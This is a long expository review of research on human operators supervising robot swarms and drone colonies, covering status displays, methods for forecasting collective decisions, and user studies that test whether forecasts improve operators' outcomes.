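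Repeated commands are more clearly a mistake, because a colony needs to receive *abandon* only once. Under the consensus algorithm, repeats averaged only 1.2% with drones and 2.7% with icons. On hard decisions, however, they reached 25% for one person in the icon group. Under the operator-led algorithm, repeats on hard decisions averaged 13% with drones and 11% with icons.

Roundtree and colleagues say the likely cause was a mismatch between the algorithm and the display. When a hub moved, a few drones sometimes failed to move with it. Drones receive commands only inside the hub, so these drones did not get the command to abandon a site and might keep visiting it. The site's window still counted them as supporters. An operator who had ordered the colony to abandon the site then saw support above zero, or drones still flying there, and could reasonably conclude that the command had failed.

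One proposed remedy is to show zero support as soon as the operator abandons a site, and to stop drawing lost drones after a while. This would probably reduce the repeats, but it would hide a real fault from the person responsible for noticing it. The researchers' other suggestion, to show how many drones are lost, is better. A window that read "0% support, 6 drones out of contact" would show the operator why drones were still at the site and that the colony had shrunk.

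### Two operators and nine robots

With more than one operator, each person also has to know what the others are doing. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, studied this with 18 students working in pairs. Each pair had eight minutes to use nine real robots to move six objects into a goal area. The students gave commands by pointing a tablet's camera at the robots and moving virtual copies of the robots or objects on the screen.

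Every pair played once with each of four displays, in random order:

- *No information* let the students give commands but told them nothing about the robots' status.
- *Central* attached a status label and a direction arrow to each robot, and showed the teammate's commands on the robot or object concerned.
- *Peripheral* put panels at the edge of the screen, with an icon for each robot and object, a blinking mark for errors, and a log of the teammate's last three commands.
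- *Mixed* combined the central and peripheral displays.

The displays made no significant difference to the points scored. Pairs improved from game to game as they got used to real robots, which could have hidden a small effect. Even without status information, the students could see the robots in front of them, which the operator of a remote colony cannot do.

The displays differed more in students' opinions than in scores. The published preference scores imply that all 18 students ranked the mixed display first and the one without information last. The central display did best for understanding what the robots were doing. For understanding what a teammate intended, the peripheral display did better than the central one, and the mixed display did better than both. Labels on the robots therefore seem more useful for following the robots than for understanding teammates, for which a shared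 panel seems better.

These rankings come from questionnaires rather than probes, so they don't show who actually knew more. The statistical test compared all four displays together, including one that gave no information, so a significant result doesn't establish whether central or peripheral was better. When choosing between those two, only 10 of the 18 students preferred central. Nine robots are also far too few to be a collective, and a label on each of 800 drones would be unreadable.

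*On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (2021) points out that remote operators with poor connections may lose different amounts of information, leaving one with less awareness or more work than another. Two people looking at the same kind of display could then disagree about where a colony is heading.

### When a single robot matters

It is hard to tell from totals which robot has broken down. If 6 drones out of 200 fail, a colony's icon barely changes and doesn't show where they are. Later work from Patel's group kept a view of each robot to identify faulty ones. *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) describes an interface in which a small panel follows every robot in view and shows an error message if it malfunctions. Another panel at the side marks the faulty robots.

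That is a designer's judgement about what operators need, and the experimental support for it is indirect. Walker's participants strongly preferred to see every robot, although it didn't improve their predictions. Roundtree and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people did worse with abstract displays than with displays of every robot when they had to steer a swarm to some places and away from others. Neither task involved diagnosing a fault. Patel and colleagues left for future work the question of how long operators take to resolve a problem.

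The lost drones in the four-colony task would make a good test. Researchers could leave some drones behind when a hub moves and ask operators to find out which colony had lost them, where they were, and whether the loss changed the decision. One group of operators would see only totals, a second would see every drone throughout, and a third would see totals but could open a map of one colony's drones.

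## How can a collective's future state be predicted?

Neither display of the four colonies showed predictions, so the operator had to judge how each decision would turn out. A computer can make that judgement instead, using methods that differ mainly in how much detail they track. Some follow every drone, some only count the supporters of each site, and some treat the group as a cloud that drifts and spreads.

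### Simulating every robot

The most direct method is to run many simulated copies of the colony and count how many choose each site. An experimenter could use the same method to mark projection probes. For a live forecast, the copies have to run faster than real time. If 70 of 100 runs end at Far, the forecast is a 70% chance that the colony will choose Far. The limited number of runs alone gives this forecast a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which falls to about 3 points with 1,000 runs.

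For the four-colony task, Cody and colleagues published the probability of every change a drone can make. A forecaster also needs each drone's present state, which is harder to obtain. This includes its location, the site it supports and its last 15 messages, or 3,000 messages per colony, and the operator's interface may receive only totals. In the published model, an uncommitted drone in the hub is nine times as likely to leave as one outside is to return. Unless another drone recruits it, it therefore spends about 90% of its time outside, where it can't be recruited. A total of 80 uncommitted drones doesn't show how many are in the hub. A forecaster with only totals can run the model repeatedly from different plausible arrangements of the drones, but the forecast will be less certain.

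Simulating one colony takes a moderate amount of computation. Following 200 drones for five minutes in one-second steps takes 60,000 updates, so 100 runs take 6 million. With four known sites, the operator can do nothing, investigate one site or abandon one site, which gives nine options. Comparing them takes 54 million updates, which an ordinary computer can probably finish in seconds if the rules are this simple. Sequences of commands take more computation, because two commands in a row give 81 combinations and three give 729.

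A simulation can forecast as far ahead as the operator likes, but it can't include a site that no drone has found. Any errors in its rules also carry over into the forecast. Cody and colleagues fitted a curve to 50 simulated explorations to estimate how readily drones discover sites, and wind or tall buildings would change that curve. Using an older version of the rules can also reverse a forecast. The colonies that Roundtree and colleagues studied ran the distance-correcting algorithm, so a simulator running the original rules would predict too often that near sites win.

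### Rules of thumb

A method that needs much less computation applies a fixed rule to the present totals. In 2024, Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams added such forecasts to the Oregon State icon display in *Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations*. One version of their display marks each possible command as good, neutral or bad for the colony. A more detailed version shows how the command would change support for the leading site and the likelihood that the colony will choose the best site it has found.

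In the detailed version, an *investigate* command adds 20 supporters to the chosen site, twice as many as in Cody and colleagues' version. An *abandon* command moves all of a site's supporters to the other sites, in proportion to the support those sites already have.

Suppose a colony of 200 has 60 drones favouring Near, 40 favouring Far, 20 favouring a third site and 80 uncommitted. If the operator abandons Near, its 60 supporters go to Far and the third site in the ratio 40 to 20:

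| | Near | Far | Third site | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| After abandoning Near | 0 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| After also investigating Far | 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 |

In this version of the task, drones start committing once half the colony favours one site. The rule therefore predicts that abandoning Near isn't enough to get Far chosen, but that following it with one *investigate* command just reaches that threshold.

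The calculation is instant and needs only five numbers, but it ignores the sites' values and distances. If the third site were 150 m away with a value of 0.7, and Far were 350 m away with a value of 1.0, the distance-correcting algorithm would make Far recruit 6.7 times as strongly as the third site, not twice. If that ratio held while all 60 freed drones found a new site, about 52 would join Far and 8 the third site, giving Far 92 supporters instead of 80. Some of the 80 uncommitted drones would join Far too, so it might pass the threshold without the second command.

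The rule also doesn't predict when Far would reach 100, although Bhagat Smith and colleagues intend it to show effects over more than a minute. If no other site has supporters, the rule has no proportions to share by. The rule is best at showing the direction of a command's effect. Its "likelihood" is a score calculated from current support, and nobody has shown that colonies given a score of 70% go on to choose the best site 70% of the time.

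### Equations and tipping points

Equations for the share of robots supporting each site can capture the feedback that a rule of thumb leaves out. Zakir and colleagues give a simple pair for a choice between two sites, A and B, under cross-inhibition. Write a and b for the shares of the swarm supporting each site, u for the uncommitted share, and q<sub>A</sub> and q<sub>B</sub> for the sites' values. If robots change their minds only because of messages from other robots, then

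$$\frac{da}{dt} = a\,(q_A u - q_B b), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = b\,(q_B u - q_A a)$$

In each equation, the first term is recruitment of uncommitted robots and the second is the loss of supporters who meet the other side.

Let A have a value of 1 and B a value of 0.82, and let both be equally easy to reach. Support stops changing when u = 0.82b and a = 0.82u. In a swarm of 200, that means about 54 robots for A, 80 for B and 66 uncommitted. This balance is unstable, like a ball on a ridge, and moving six robots in either direction decides the outcome:

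| Support A | Support B | Uncommitted | Change in A per unit of time | Change in B per unit of time | Eventual winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 80 | 66 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 60 | 74 | 66 | +1.6 | −2.2 | A |
| 48 | 86 | 66 | −1.1 | +2.6 | B |

In the second row, A wins despite being 14 robots behind, because its supporters recruit and inhibit more strongly. At the balance point, A needs only 0.82² (67%) as many supporters as B. An operator who expected the current leader to win would therefore be wrong.

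Solving these equations takes a tiny fraction of a second, however large the swarm. But they describe an infinitely large swarm, in which chance averages out, so they predict a certain win for A in the second row. A standard approximation for random fluctuations near a balance point gives A only about an 85% chance of winning with 200 robots, and about 70% with 50 robots in the same proportions. In Zakir and colleagues' simulations, larger swarms also settled on the poorer site less often.

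They used the Gillespie algorithm to get such probabilities without following each robot. It tracks only the number of robots in each state, randomly draws the time until the next change and the type of change, updates the counts and repeats. Many runs give the probability of each outcome, with far less computation than simulating 200 moving drones.

The equations can still be too simple. Zakir and colleagues found that the basic pair matched only the general shape of their simulation results. They got close numerical agreement after adding separate terms for robots measuring a site and robots broadcasting an opinion. For the drones in the four-colony task, an equation would also need to include flight times, because they are why Near beats Far.

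Prediction is more complicated when there are more sites. *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* (2016) maps the conditions under which only the best site can win, whatever the starting support. Under some of these conditions, however, the best site never gathers enough support for a quorum, so the forecast would be that the swarm makes no decision. This outcome becomes more likely as the number of similar sites grows.

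The right equations can also show that a group's course cannot last while the group still looks stable to observers. Colombo, Eyrea Irazú and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making*, modelled a group made of two tight clusters with few links between them, each led towards a different heading. While the two headings are close, the group travels on a compromise course. Past a certain angle, no stable compromise exists, but the group stays near the old course for a while before departing from it. Members with no preferred heading prolong this delay by damping the group's movements. If the angle widens steadily, the extra angle before the departure becomes visible grows with the two-thirds power of the damping, so eight times the damping gives four times the extra angle.

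### Probabilistic model checking

For a delivery mission, the operator mainly wants to know whether the drones will finish in time. In *Successful swarms* (2023), Gu, Hunt and colleagues at Glasgow and Southampton predicted this using probabilistic model checking, which engineers normally use to verify a design before building it. They ran it during the mission, starting from the drones' current state.

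Their model is a continuous-time Markov chain. This is a list of states with a rate for each possible move between them, in which the next move depends only on the present state. If a move has rate λ, the chance that it happens within t seconds, with no other move competing, is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

Gu and colleagues kept the list finite by dividing the map into rings around the hub, numbered 0 (the hub) to 7, and the battery into four levels (high, mid, low and critical). A drone carrying a parcel to ring 3 moves out one ring at a time while its battery drains, with a small chance of failing in each ring. After delivering, it flies back and takes the nearest remaining task. If recharging is switched on, a drone whose battery becomes critical returns to the hub to recharge, and its parcel goes back on the task list. The team took the rates from HARIS, the simulator in which they tested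 the method.

The question to the model checker, a program called PRISM, is

$$P_{=?}\,[\,F^{\le T}\ \text{all delivered}\,]$$

which means "What is the probability that, at some point within time T, every parcel has been delivered?"

An exact answer requires every combination of the drones' positions, batteries and tasks. For one drone with one parcel, that is at most 113 states, so Gu and colleagues worked out those answers in advance. For a whole mission with five parcels in ring 1, the number grows about sixtyfold with each drone:

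| Drones | States |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 79,000 |
| 3 | 4.8 million |
| 4 | 270 million |
| 5 | 12 billion |

The exact calculation took almost three days with four drones and ran out of memory with five. Adding parcels increases the computation much less than adding drones, since each parcel adds only 120 states to the one-drone model.

Gu and colleagues therefore used statistical model checking, which simulates many random runs of the chain and counts how often the mission succeeds. With four drones it took under one second, and its estimates were always within 2% of the exact answer in 100 trials for each number of drones. Sampling works on larger models because its margin of error depends on the number of runs, not the number of states.

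The 2% figure measures how closely sampling reproduces the model, so it doesn't show how well the model predicts a real flight. Gu and colleagues assume, for example, that drones succeed or fail independently, so they calculate the chance that all current deliveries succeed by multiplying the drones' individual chances. If ten drones each have a 98% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed comes out at 82%. But if the main danger is a storm that would stop all ten or none, the true figure is closer to 98%. The team plans to test the method on real drones.

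Four drones are also far fewer than a collective's 50, and in HARIS a central program assigns the parcels, so there is no group decision to forecast. The same technique could work on a colony if the model counted the drones in each state instead of tracking each one. With two sites, 200 interchangeable drones can divide among A, B and uncommitted in 20,301 ways, few enough to compute an exact answer. With four sites, the number is about 70 million. If the model also records whether each drone is inside or outside the hub, it rises to about 1.8 × 10<sup>15</sup>, and sampling is again the only practical choice.

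### Why the length of a delay isn't enough

When a Markov chain models flight time as an exponential delay, a drone that has been flying for nine seconds is no closer to arriving, on average, than one that has just taken off. Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime*, found in preliminary tests that the drones' timings didn't follow this pattern, so they split every step into four stages that a drone must complete in order. The total time for a step then follows an Erlang distribution.

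For a step averaging 10 seconds, each stage averages 2.5 seconds. The chance of finishing the whole step within t seconds is

$$1 - e^{-x}\left(1 + x + \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{x^3}{6}\right), \qquad x = \frac{4t}{10}$$

The average is the same as before, but very short and very long times become much rarer:

| | Exponential delay | Four-stage Erlang delay |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for one step | 10 s | 10 s |
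| Chance of finishing within 2 s | 18% | 0.9% |
| Time by which one step is 99% likely to be done | 46 s | 25 s |
| The same for 40 steps in a row, averaging 400 s in total | 562 s | 477 s |

Abioye and colleagues' display shows the time at which the chance of finishing the mission reaches 99%. They chose this because operators might find a bare probability hard to interpret. With exponential delays, an operator could think a mission was running late when it was on schedule, and send drones it didn't need.

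More stages would make the timing more regular but add more states. Abioye and colleagues chose four to balance accuracy against computing time. They also added a fifth battery level and removed random drone failures, to spare participants the stress of losing drones unexpectedly. The forecasts still needed so much computing power that the team ran the simulator on a rented server with 16 virtual processors.

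A 99% completion time is deliberately cautious. For a single step averaging 10 seconds, it is 25 seconds, and an operator who sees this labelled "estimated completion time" may think 25 seconds is typical. The 99% time is also harder to estimate by sampling than an average is, because in 100 runs it depends on the slowest one or two.

### Asking "what if?"

Before choosing a command, an operator needs to know what difference it would make. A computer with a model of the mission can estimate this by changing one thing and rerunning the forecast. Abioye and colleagues' interface forecasts the mission with the current drones, with one more and with one fewer. The buttons for adding and removing drones show how much time each change would gain or lose. Gu and colleagues used what-if queries to compare missions with and without recharging, and to weigh the higher chance of success from faster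 drones against the extra recharges they need.

Each answer assumes that the operator makes that change and no other. If an extra drone is forecast to save 30 seconds, but the operator sends it home a minute later, the saving no longer applies.

Sampling error also makes forecasts harder to compare, because two forecasts that can each be off by 2% can differ by 4% even when the command has no effect. The usual remedy is to use the same random numbers for both, so that a drone delayed by wind in one forecast meets the same wind in the other. Most of the sampling error then cancels out when the two forecasts are compared.

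The model also has to represent what the *abandon* command does. If it has learned only from undisturbed colonies, it may forecast them well but have no basis for predicting the command's effect.

### Learned forecasts

Engineers can train a neural network on recorded or simulated swarms instead of writing down the rules. In *One Future, Every Robot* (Gazzaev, Gavrilov and Muravyov, 2026), each robot uses the last 16 time steps of its own position, speed and task, together with short coded messages from its neighbours, to predict a compressed description of the whole swarm two and four steps ahead. A simple formula then turns this description into ten quantities, including how well the robots' headings agree, whether they are still in contact and how many clusters they form.

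During training, a program with data on the whole swarm supplies the right answer, but the robots don't need it afterwards. The team trained the network on simulated swarms of 10 and 18 robots and tested it on swarms of up to 108. Its error was 28% lower than that of a similar network trained to predict raw positions and speeds when the swarms were of familiar kinds, and 64% to 76% lower on larger swarms and unfamiliar patterns of communication. This design might help an operator with a poor radio link, since any one robot in contact could report a forecast for the group.

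However, the prediction horizon is too short for a person to act on. In the team's flight simulations, each step lasted 0.1 seconds and robots compared plans over 0.8 seconds. That helps a robot adjust its course, but an operator overseeing a colony needs a forecast minutes ahead.

Gazzaev and colleagues also tested what-if forecasts, in which the network estimated the result of each of 25 short plans. Its estimates had 45% less error than the comparison network's, but picking the plan with the best estimate didn't lead to better choices. A forecast can improve on average and still rank the top two options in the wrong order, and the order matters more than the average error to an operator comparing commands.

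Some programs described as predictors only recognise what has already happened. *SyncSBC* (2026) trains robots to identify whether their swarm is circling, gathering or dispersing, using data recorded after the behaviour has settled. An operator could use this to identify a swarm's current behaviour, but not to predict the next one.

### Treating the swarm as a cloud

A physics-informed model combines learning with an equation that the result should obey. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, published one in June 2026 under the name PhySwarm. It describes a swarm by its density, ρ, at each place and time, with a separate density for each kind of behaviour, such as searching or carrying food home:

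$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot(u\rho) + \nabla\cdot(D\nabla\rho) + R$$

The first term on the right, advection, describes robots moving at velocity u, for instance towards food. The second, diffusion, describes them spreading from crowded places to emptier ones at a rate set by D. The third, reaction, describes robots switching from one behaviour to another without changing their total number.

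Suppose a tightly packed group searches while drifting at 0.5 m/s, with a diffusion coefficient D = 0.5 m²/s, and each robot has a 1% chance per second of switching to another behaviour. After a minute, about 45% of the robots have switched. Those still searching are centred 30 m from where the group started, and about two-thirds of them are within 8 m of that centre along the direction of travel. The amount of computation depends on how finely the map is divided, not on the number of robots.

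In PhySwarm, a neural network in each robot sets the values in the equation based on what the robot senses and remembers. The team trained the network to do the task and penalised it when the swarm's density departed from the equation or a robot's motion differed from the velocity the equation implied. They tested PhySwarm in simulation and with small wheeled robots on foraging, passing through a narrow corridor in formation, and search and rescue.

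Jin and colleagues built this to control swarms and explain their behaviour, and did not test it as a forecast for operators. The network keeps changing the equation's values in response to what the robots find, so a forecaster would have to predict what they will find and how the network will respond, which is not necessary for the drifting group. Over any long period, that would require simulating the robots.

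The evidence that real swarms follow the equation is also indirect. The team compared the actual density with the one the swarm would settle into if the current values stayed fixed. The gap stayed limited but widened temporarily when robots changed behaviour, squeezed into the corridor or reorganised after failures. An operator would most want a forecast at those times. The method becomes less reliable for small, scattered or fragmented swarms, because a few robots don't define a smooth density.

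### Why a forecast should include its uncertainty

In the two-site example, a swarm with 60 robots for A and 74 for B chooses A about 85% of the time. A display that showed only "A" would look the same at 85% as at 55%, although the operator has much more reason to keep watching at 55%.

Showing an average would be worse. In that model the winner ends up with all 200 robots, so A's average final support is 170, which almost never happens. An error bar around 170 would make A look certain to win, with only the margin slightly uncertain. When a group can settle into one of several states, the display should give the probability of each.

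The time of the decision is uncertain too. Colombo and colleagues reanalysed ten runs in which 100 small real robots chose between two identical sites. Progress towards a decision varied most between runs at about step 305, and half the runs had reached a clear majority by about step 300. A forecast of the swarm's progress would therefore be least certain around the time it typically decides. Some of this variation is expected in any group that decides at varying times, because halfway through, some runs have decided and others haven't. The researchers think the data support their theory of delayed decisions but don't prove it.

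Repeated runs capture only the uncertainty due to chance. The forecaster may also be wrong about the present state, because messages arrive late or some drones are out of contact, and the model's rules or rates may be wrong. Starting runs from different plausible states and varying the rates within reasonable limits would account for some of this extra uncertainty.

Stated probabilities can only be checked by comparing them with what happens. Across all the times a display gives A an 80% chance, the swarm should choose A about 80% of the time. Checking this takes a lot of data, because even a perfect forecaster could easily see between 13 and 19 successes in 20 such cases. Abioye and colleagues built a false forecast for comparison by adding a random 200 to 400 seconds to the current time. It looks reasonable early in a mission, but with one parcel left to deliver it still predicts a wait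 of more than three minutes.

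## Does showing operators a prediction improve the outcome?

Two research teams have tested forecasts with people supervising groups of robots. Bhagat Smith and colleagues added forecasts to the icon display for the four colonies and found that a detailed forecast was not clearly better than a simple one. Abioye and colleagues added a forecast to a drone delivery task. Far more people finished on time with the forecast than without it, but about as many finished on time with a random forecast as with the real one.

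### A simple forecast and a fuller one

Bhagat Smith and colleagues built two displays, called Simple and Informed. On both, each hub has a vertical bar that fills as more drones favour the leading site, with that site's number beside it. A dotted line marks the 100 drones needed before the colony starts to commit. A red cross covers any site the operator has told the colony to abandon.

Both displays use the team's rules of thumb to forecast what a command would do. The Simple display shows the result as a tick, a dash or a prohibition sign. The Informed display uses arrows and shading to show the size of the effect, and a blue bar to show the likelihood that the colony will choose the best site it has found.

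The researchers had 25 people use both displays on easy and hard decisions. They compared the results with those from a separate study, in which different people had used the earlier icon display, which had no forecasts.

| Measure | Simple | Informed | Earlier icon display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best site chosen, all decisions | 89.0% | 89.7% | 88.4% |
| Best site chosen, easy | 96.9% | 91.8% | 94.4% |
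| Best site chosen, hard | 81.0% | 87.5% | 81.4% |
| Average value of the chosen site | 95.4 | 96.0 | 92.1 |
| Minutes per decision | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Best site's share of all sites abandoned | 6.9% | 13.2% | 43.6% |
| *Abandon* commands per decision | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| All commands per decision | 4.7 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Probes correct, all levels | 63.8% | 64.4% | 89.9% |
| Projection probes correct | 59.8% | 63.8% | 90.2% |

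Overall accuracy with the two new displays differed by less than one percentage point. Accuracy was 6.5 points higher with the Informed display on hard decisions and 5 points lower on easy ones, but neither difference was significant. A session contained about six to eight decisions, so 6.5 points is roughly one more correct decision for every two people. If the gain is real, it would be useful because colonies get hard decisions wrong when left alone.

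The one significant advantage of the fuller forecast was small. On hard decisions, people using the Informed display chose sites worth 97.0 on average, compared with 95.9 for the Simple display. But on those decisions the best site also made up a larger share of the sites they abandoned, 14.3% against 6.5% with the Simple display (p = 0.04). The team made dozens of comparisons, so a single p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence of harm.

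Bhagat Smith and colleagues suspect that the arrows confused people and that the tick was easier to read. They also concede that their forecasts may have been too inaccurate to be useful, since a colony's behaviour depends heavily on chance and on how the drones interact. The experiment compared two ways of presenting a rough forecast, so a more accurate forecast might have produced a different result.

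### Why the earlier display is a poor comparison

The most striking change from the earlier display is that the best site's share of abandoned sites fell from 43.6% to 13.2% or less. Bhagat Smith and colleagues credit the forecasts. But people using the new displays gave about ten times as many *abandon* commands, so the smaller share does not necessarily mean that they abandoned the best site less often.

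Multiplying the share by the number of commands gives an estimate of how many mistakes people made. For every 100 decisions, they abandoned the best site about 4 times with the earlier display, 7 times with Simple and 17 times with Informed. These estimates are rough because the published averages are rounded and leave out decisions in which the operator gave no command, but they do not suggest that forecasts made this mistake rarer. The share fell because people abandoned many more poor sites. That is a sensible way to help a colony, and users of the earlier display had hardly tried it.

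The two studies set different tests, so the fall in probe scores from 89.9% to about 64% may not reflect a serious loss of awareness. In the earlier study, a site disappeared once a colony had chosen it, so some later decisions had fewer options. In the new one, every colony always had at least four sites to choose from, and the researchers made sure the hard decisions stayed difficult throughout. They also rewrote some of the probes, for example changing "Is Site 16 likely to be selected by Swarm III?" to "Which Swarm can select the optimal site faster by investigating Site 16?"

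Guessing explains only a little of the gap. A person who knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest would average 90% on yes-or-no questions and 85% on questions with four possible answers. The other 20 points or so could come from harder questions, harder decisions or poorer awareness. Awareness may have been poorer because people rarely opened the pop-up windows, which had held the exact numbers that many of the earlier probes asked about. They right-clicked on sites about 12 times with the new displays, compared with 82 times with the earlier one.

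Everyone in the new study used a display with forecasts, so it can't show whether having a forecast is better than having none. Bhagat Smith and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their results support building forecasts into displays. The improvements they cite could equally come from the progress bar and the red cross. For example, repeated orders to abandon the same site almost disappeared, but a large red cross over the site is enough to explain that.

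### Forty parcels in six minutes

Abioye and colleagues did test people without a forecast. They recruited 180 people online, only 3% of whom had first-hand experience with drones or swarms, and split them evenly across three experiments. Each person flew the same kind of mission twice, with a different display each time, and half saw the displays in the opposite order.

The mission was to deliver 40 parcels within six minutes for no more than £2,000. A central program sent each free drone to the nearest waiting parcel. The operator's only decision was how many drones to use, from three to ten.

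Every display showed the time left, the share of parcels delivered and the money spent. The forecast displays added an estimated completion time in a circle coloured green, yellow or red depending on whether the estimate fell before, near or after the deadline. Their buttons for adding and removing a drone showed the expected change in time and cost.

With n drones in use, the mission cost this many pounds per second:

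$$0.1n^2 + 1.3$$

Because the number of drones is squared, catching up late is expensive. Seven drones flying for 320 seconds cost £1,984. An operator who uses five drones for 192 seconds and then ten for the remaining 128 gets the same total flying time for £2,176. (The costs the team reports are higher than this formula gives for the average numbers of drones, so the example only illustrates why delay costs money.)

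The first experiment compared no forecast with an accurate one from Gu and colleagues' model. Experiment 2A compared no forecast with a random one, and 2B compared the random forecast with the accurate one.

| | 1: none | 1: accurate | 2A: none | 2A: random | 2B: random | 2B: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered everything in time | 48.3% | 76.7% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 81.7% | 76.7% |
| Same, and within 10% of the budget | 31.7% | 58.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
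| Average parcels delivered | 38.80 | 39.55 | 38.50 | 39.61 | 39.53 | 39.67 |
| Average time taken | 329 s | 314 s | 333 s | 302 s | 297 s | 313 s |
| Average drones in use | 5.79 | 6.10 | 5.57 | 6.45 | 6.68 | 6.29 |
| Cost per parcel | £52.85 | £52.83 | £51.46 | £54.40 | £55.47 | £53.51 |

With the accurate forecast, 46 of 60 people delivered everything in time, compared with 29 without it. Abioye and colleagues did not test this difference statistically, and we can't tell from the published counts how many people succeeded both times. But even in the least favourable case, a gap of 17 people would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.01).

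The random forecast did just as well as the accurate one. In experiment 2A, 46 people finished in time with the random forecast and 25 without any forecast. In experiment 2B, where people used both kinds of forecast, 49 finished with the random one and 46 with the accurate one, a difference that could easily be chance.

No more than six of the 60 people in any condition finished in time and under the £2,000 budget, so the researchers also counted those who finished for £1,800 to £2,200.

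### Why a random forecast helped

People with a forecast finished more often mainly because they used more drones. Each parcel took 48 to 50 drone-seconds in all six conditions (the average number of drones multiplied by the average time, divided by the parcels delivered), so the display hardly affected how much each drone achieved. At that rate, 40 parcels need about 1,960 drone-seconds, or 5.4 drones flying for the full six minutes. People without a forecast averaged 5.6 to 5.8 drones, which is barely enough, while people with either forecast averaged 6.1 to 6.7.

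The random forecast led people to add drones because it increasingly predicted that the mission would finish late. It added a random 200 to 400 seconds to the current time, so the predicted finish moved later as the mission went on, while the deadline stayed at 360 seconds. The chance of it showing a late finish was 20% at the start of a mission, 50% after one minute, and 100% from 160 seconds onwards. For more than half of the allotted time, the display therefore always showed a false warning that the mission would miss its deadline.

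Abioye and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of a good forecast from the effect of having any forecast, but they compared a good forecast with an alarm that was always on. This makes the experiment harder to interpret. The alarm was useful because people tended to use too few drones, and it would only have wasted money if they had tended to use too many.

The forecast was also never falsely reassuring late in a mission. False reassurance is the more dangerous error for oversight, because an operator who wrongly believes all is well has no reason to step in. A forecast that was always too optimistic might have left operators worse off than no forecast, but nobody has tested one on this task.

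The accurate forecast was also conservative, since it showed the time by which the mission was 99% likely to be complete. One participant described adding and removing drones to "hover around the 6-minute mark". Anyone who managed this would usually finish early and pay for more drones than the mission needed.

### What accuracy was worth

In experiment 2B, people used 6% fewer drones with the accurate forecast than with the random one (p = 0.049) and paid 3.5% less per parcel (p = 0.034), a saving of about £78 over a full mission. The random forecast raised the cost of each parcel by £2.94 compared with no forecast, while the accurate one left it unchanged.

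The evidence that accuracy helped people meet both goals at once is weaker. The accurate forecast raised the number who finished in time and within 10% of the budget from 19 to 35, while the random one raised it from 19 to 25. That comparison favours accuracy, but a different group of people used each forecast. In the direct comparison, where the same 60 people used both, 30 met both goals with the accurate forecast and 26 with the random one. That difference is not statistically significant, whichever individuals succeeded with each forecast.

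Abioye and colleagues suggest that the task was so simple that a hint about the deadline was enough, and they expect accuracy to matter more on complex missions. This is plausible, because an operator with only one decision to make can benefit from a general hint. In the four-colony task, however, a constant warning that something was wrong would not show the operator which colony needed help or which site to support.

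### Other reasons the forecast displays may have done better

The researchers included the random forecast because of the placebo effect, in which people do better because they believe they are getting help. Research on this effect has produced mixed results. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, in which participants solved word puzzles. Some of them falsely believed that an AI system was adapting the task to them. This belief raised their expectations of their own performance, and participants who expected to do better solved more puzzles. That correlation doesn't show that the belief improved their scores, because people who are good at puzzles have reason to expect to do better.

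*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) found that people with a fake AI system performed better and responded faster, even when the experimenters had told them to expect poor performance. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) found no such improvement. In that study, 28 participants clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse, which the experimenters sometimes described as having AI support. Participants expected to do better with the "AI" mouse, but their speed, accuracy and workload stayed the same.

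A placebo effect may therefore have contributed to the extra deliveries in the drone experiments, but the false warnings are a simpler explanation. They gave people a specific reason to add drones, and the added drones are enough to account for the increase.

Two features of the design also favoured both forecasts over none. Only the forecast displays showed what adding or removing a drone would cost, a difference Abioye and colleagues acknowledge they overlooked. Everyone also practised on the forecast display before starting, so the people who then flew without a forecast lost a tool they had just learned to use.

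A fairer test would show the costs to everyone and compare the model with simpler kinds of help, such as a reminder every minute to check progress against the clock, or a projection from the current delivery rate. For instance, if the drones have delivered 18 parcels after 180 seconds, they will need about 400 seconds for all 40, so the operator should add a drone. One participant described doing a similar calculation mentally in the mission without a forecast. If a display that did this arithmetic helped operators as much as the formal model, the model would add little on a task this simple.

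### Did people step in earlier?

Abioye and colleagues describe the forecast as "an early warning system for critical mission failure". Their evidence is a graph of the average number of drones over time. Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2024) first reported experiment 1 in *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance*. They noted that people without a forecast started with the fewest drones and ended with the most, and suggested that these people may have realised very late that they might not finish. The 2025 paper repeats this suggestion as a possibility in its results but presents it as an observation in its discussion.

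The graph fits that explanation. So does the cost formula, because it made adding drones late a poor choice, which people would presumably avoid if they saw the problem coming. But an average over 60 people doesn't show when any one of them noticed a problem. If the graph includes only missions still in progress, the late rise could also be partly due to a change in which missions are being averaged. Missions with plenty of drones finish first and drop out, leaving the slower ones, whose operators have the most reason to add drones.

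The same difficulty affects experiment 2A. With the random forecast, the average number of drones rose sharply at around 300 seconds and then fell. The researchers suggest that people first believed the warning of failure and then realised it was wrong. However, the average mission in that condition ended at 302 seconds, so the number of missions in progress was also changing quickly then.

A more direct test would measure how long the operator in each mission took to add a drone once those in use could no longer meet the deadline. The team has published its simulator logs, so other researchers could attempt this without a new experiment.

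Even a clear result would apply to only one kind of failure, slow progress, because the study included no random breakdowns or group decisions. Predicting when ten centrally directed drones will finish their deliveries is very different from predicting that a colony of 200 will settle on the wrong site.

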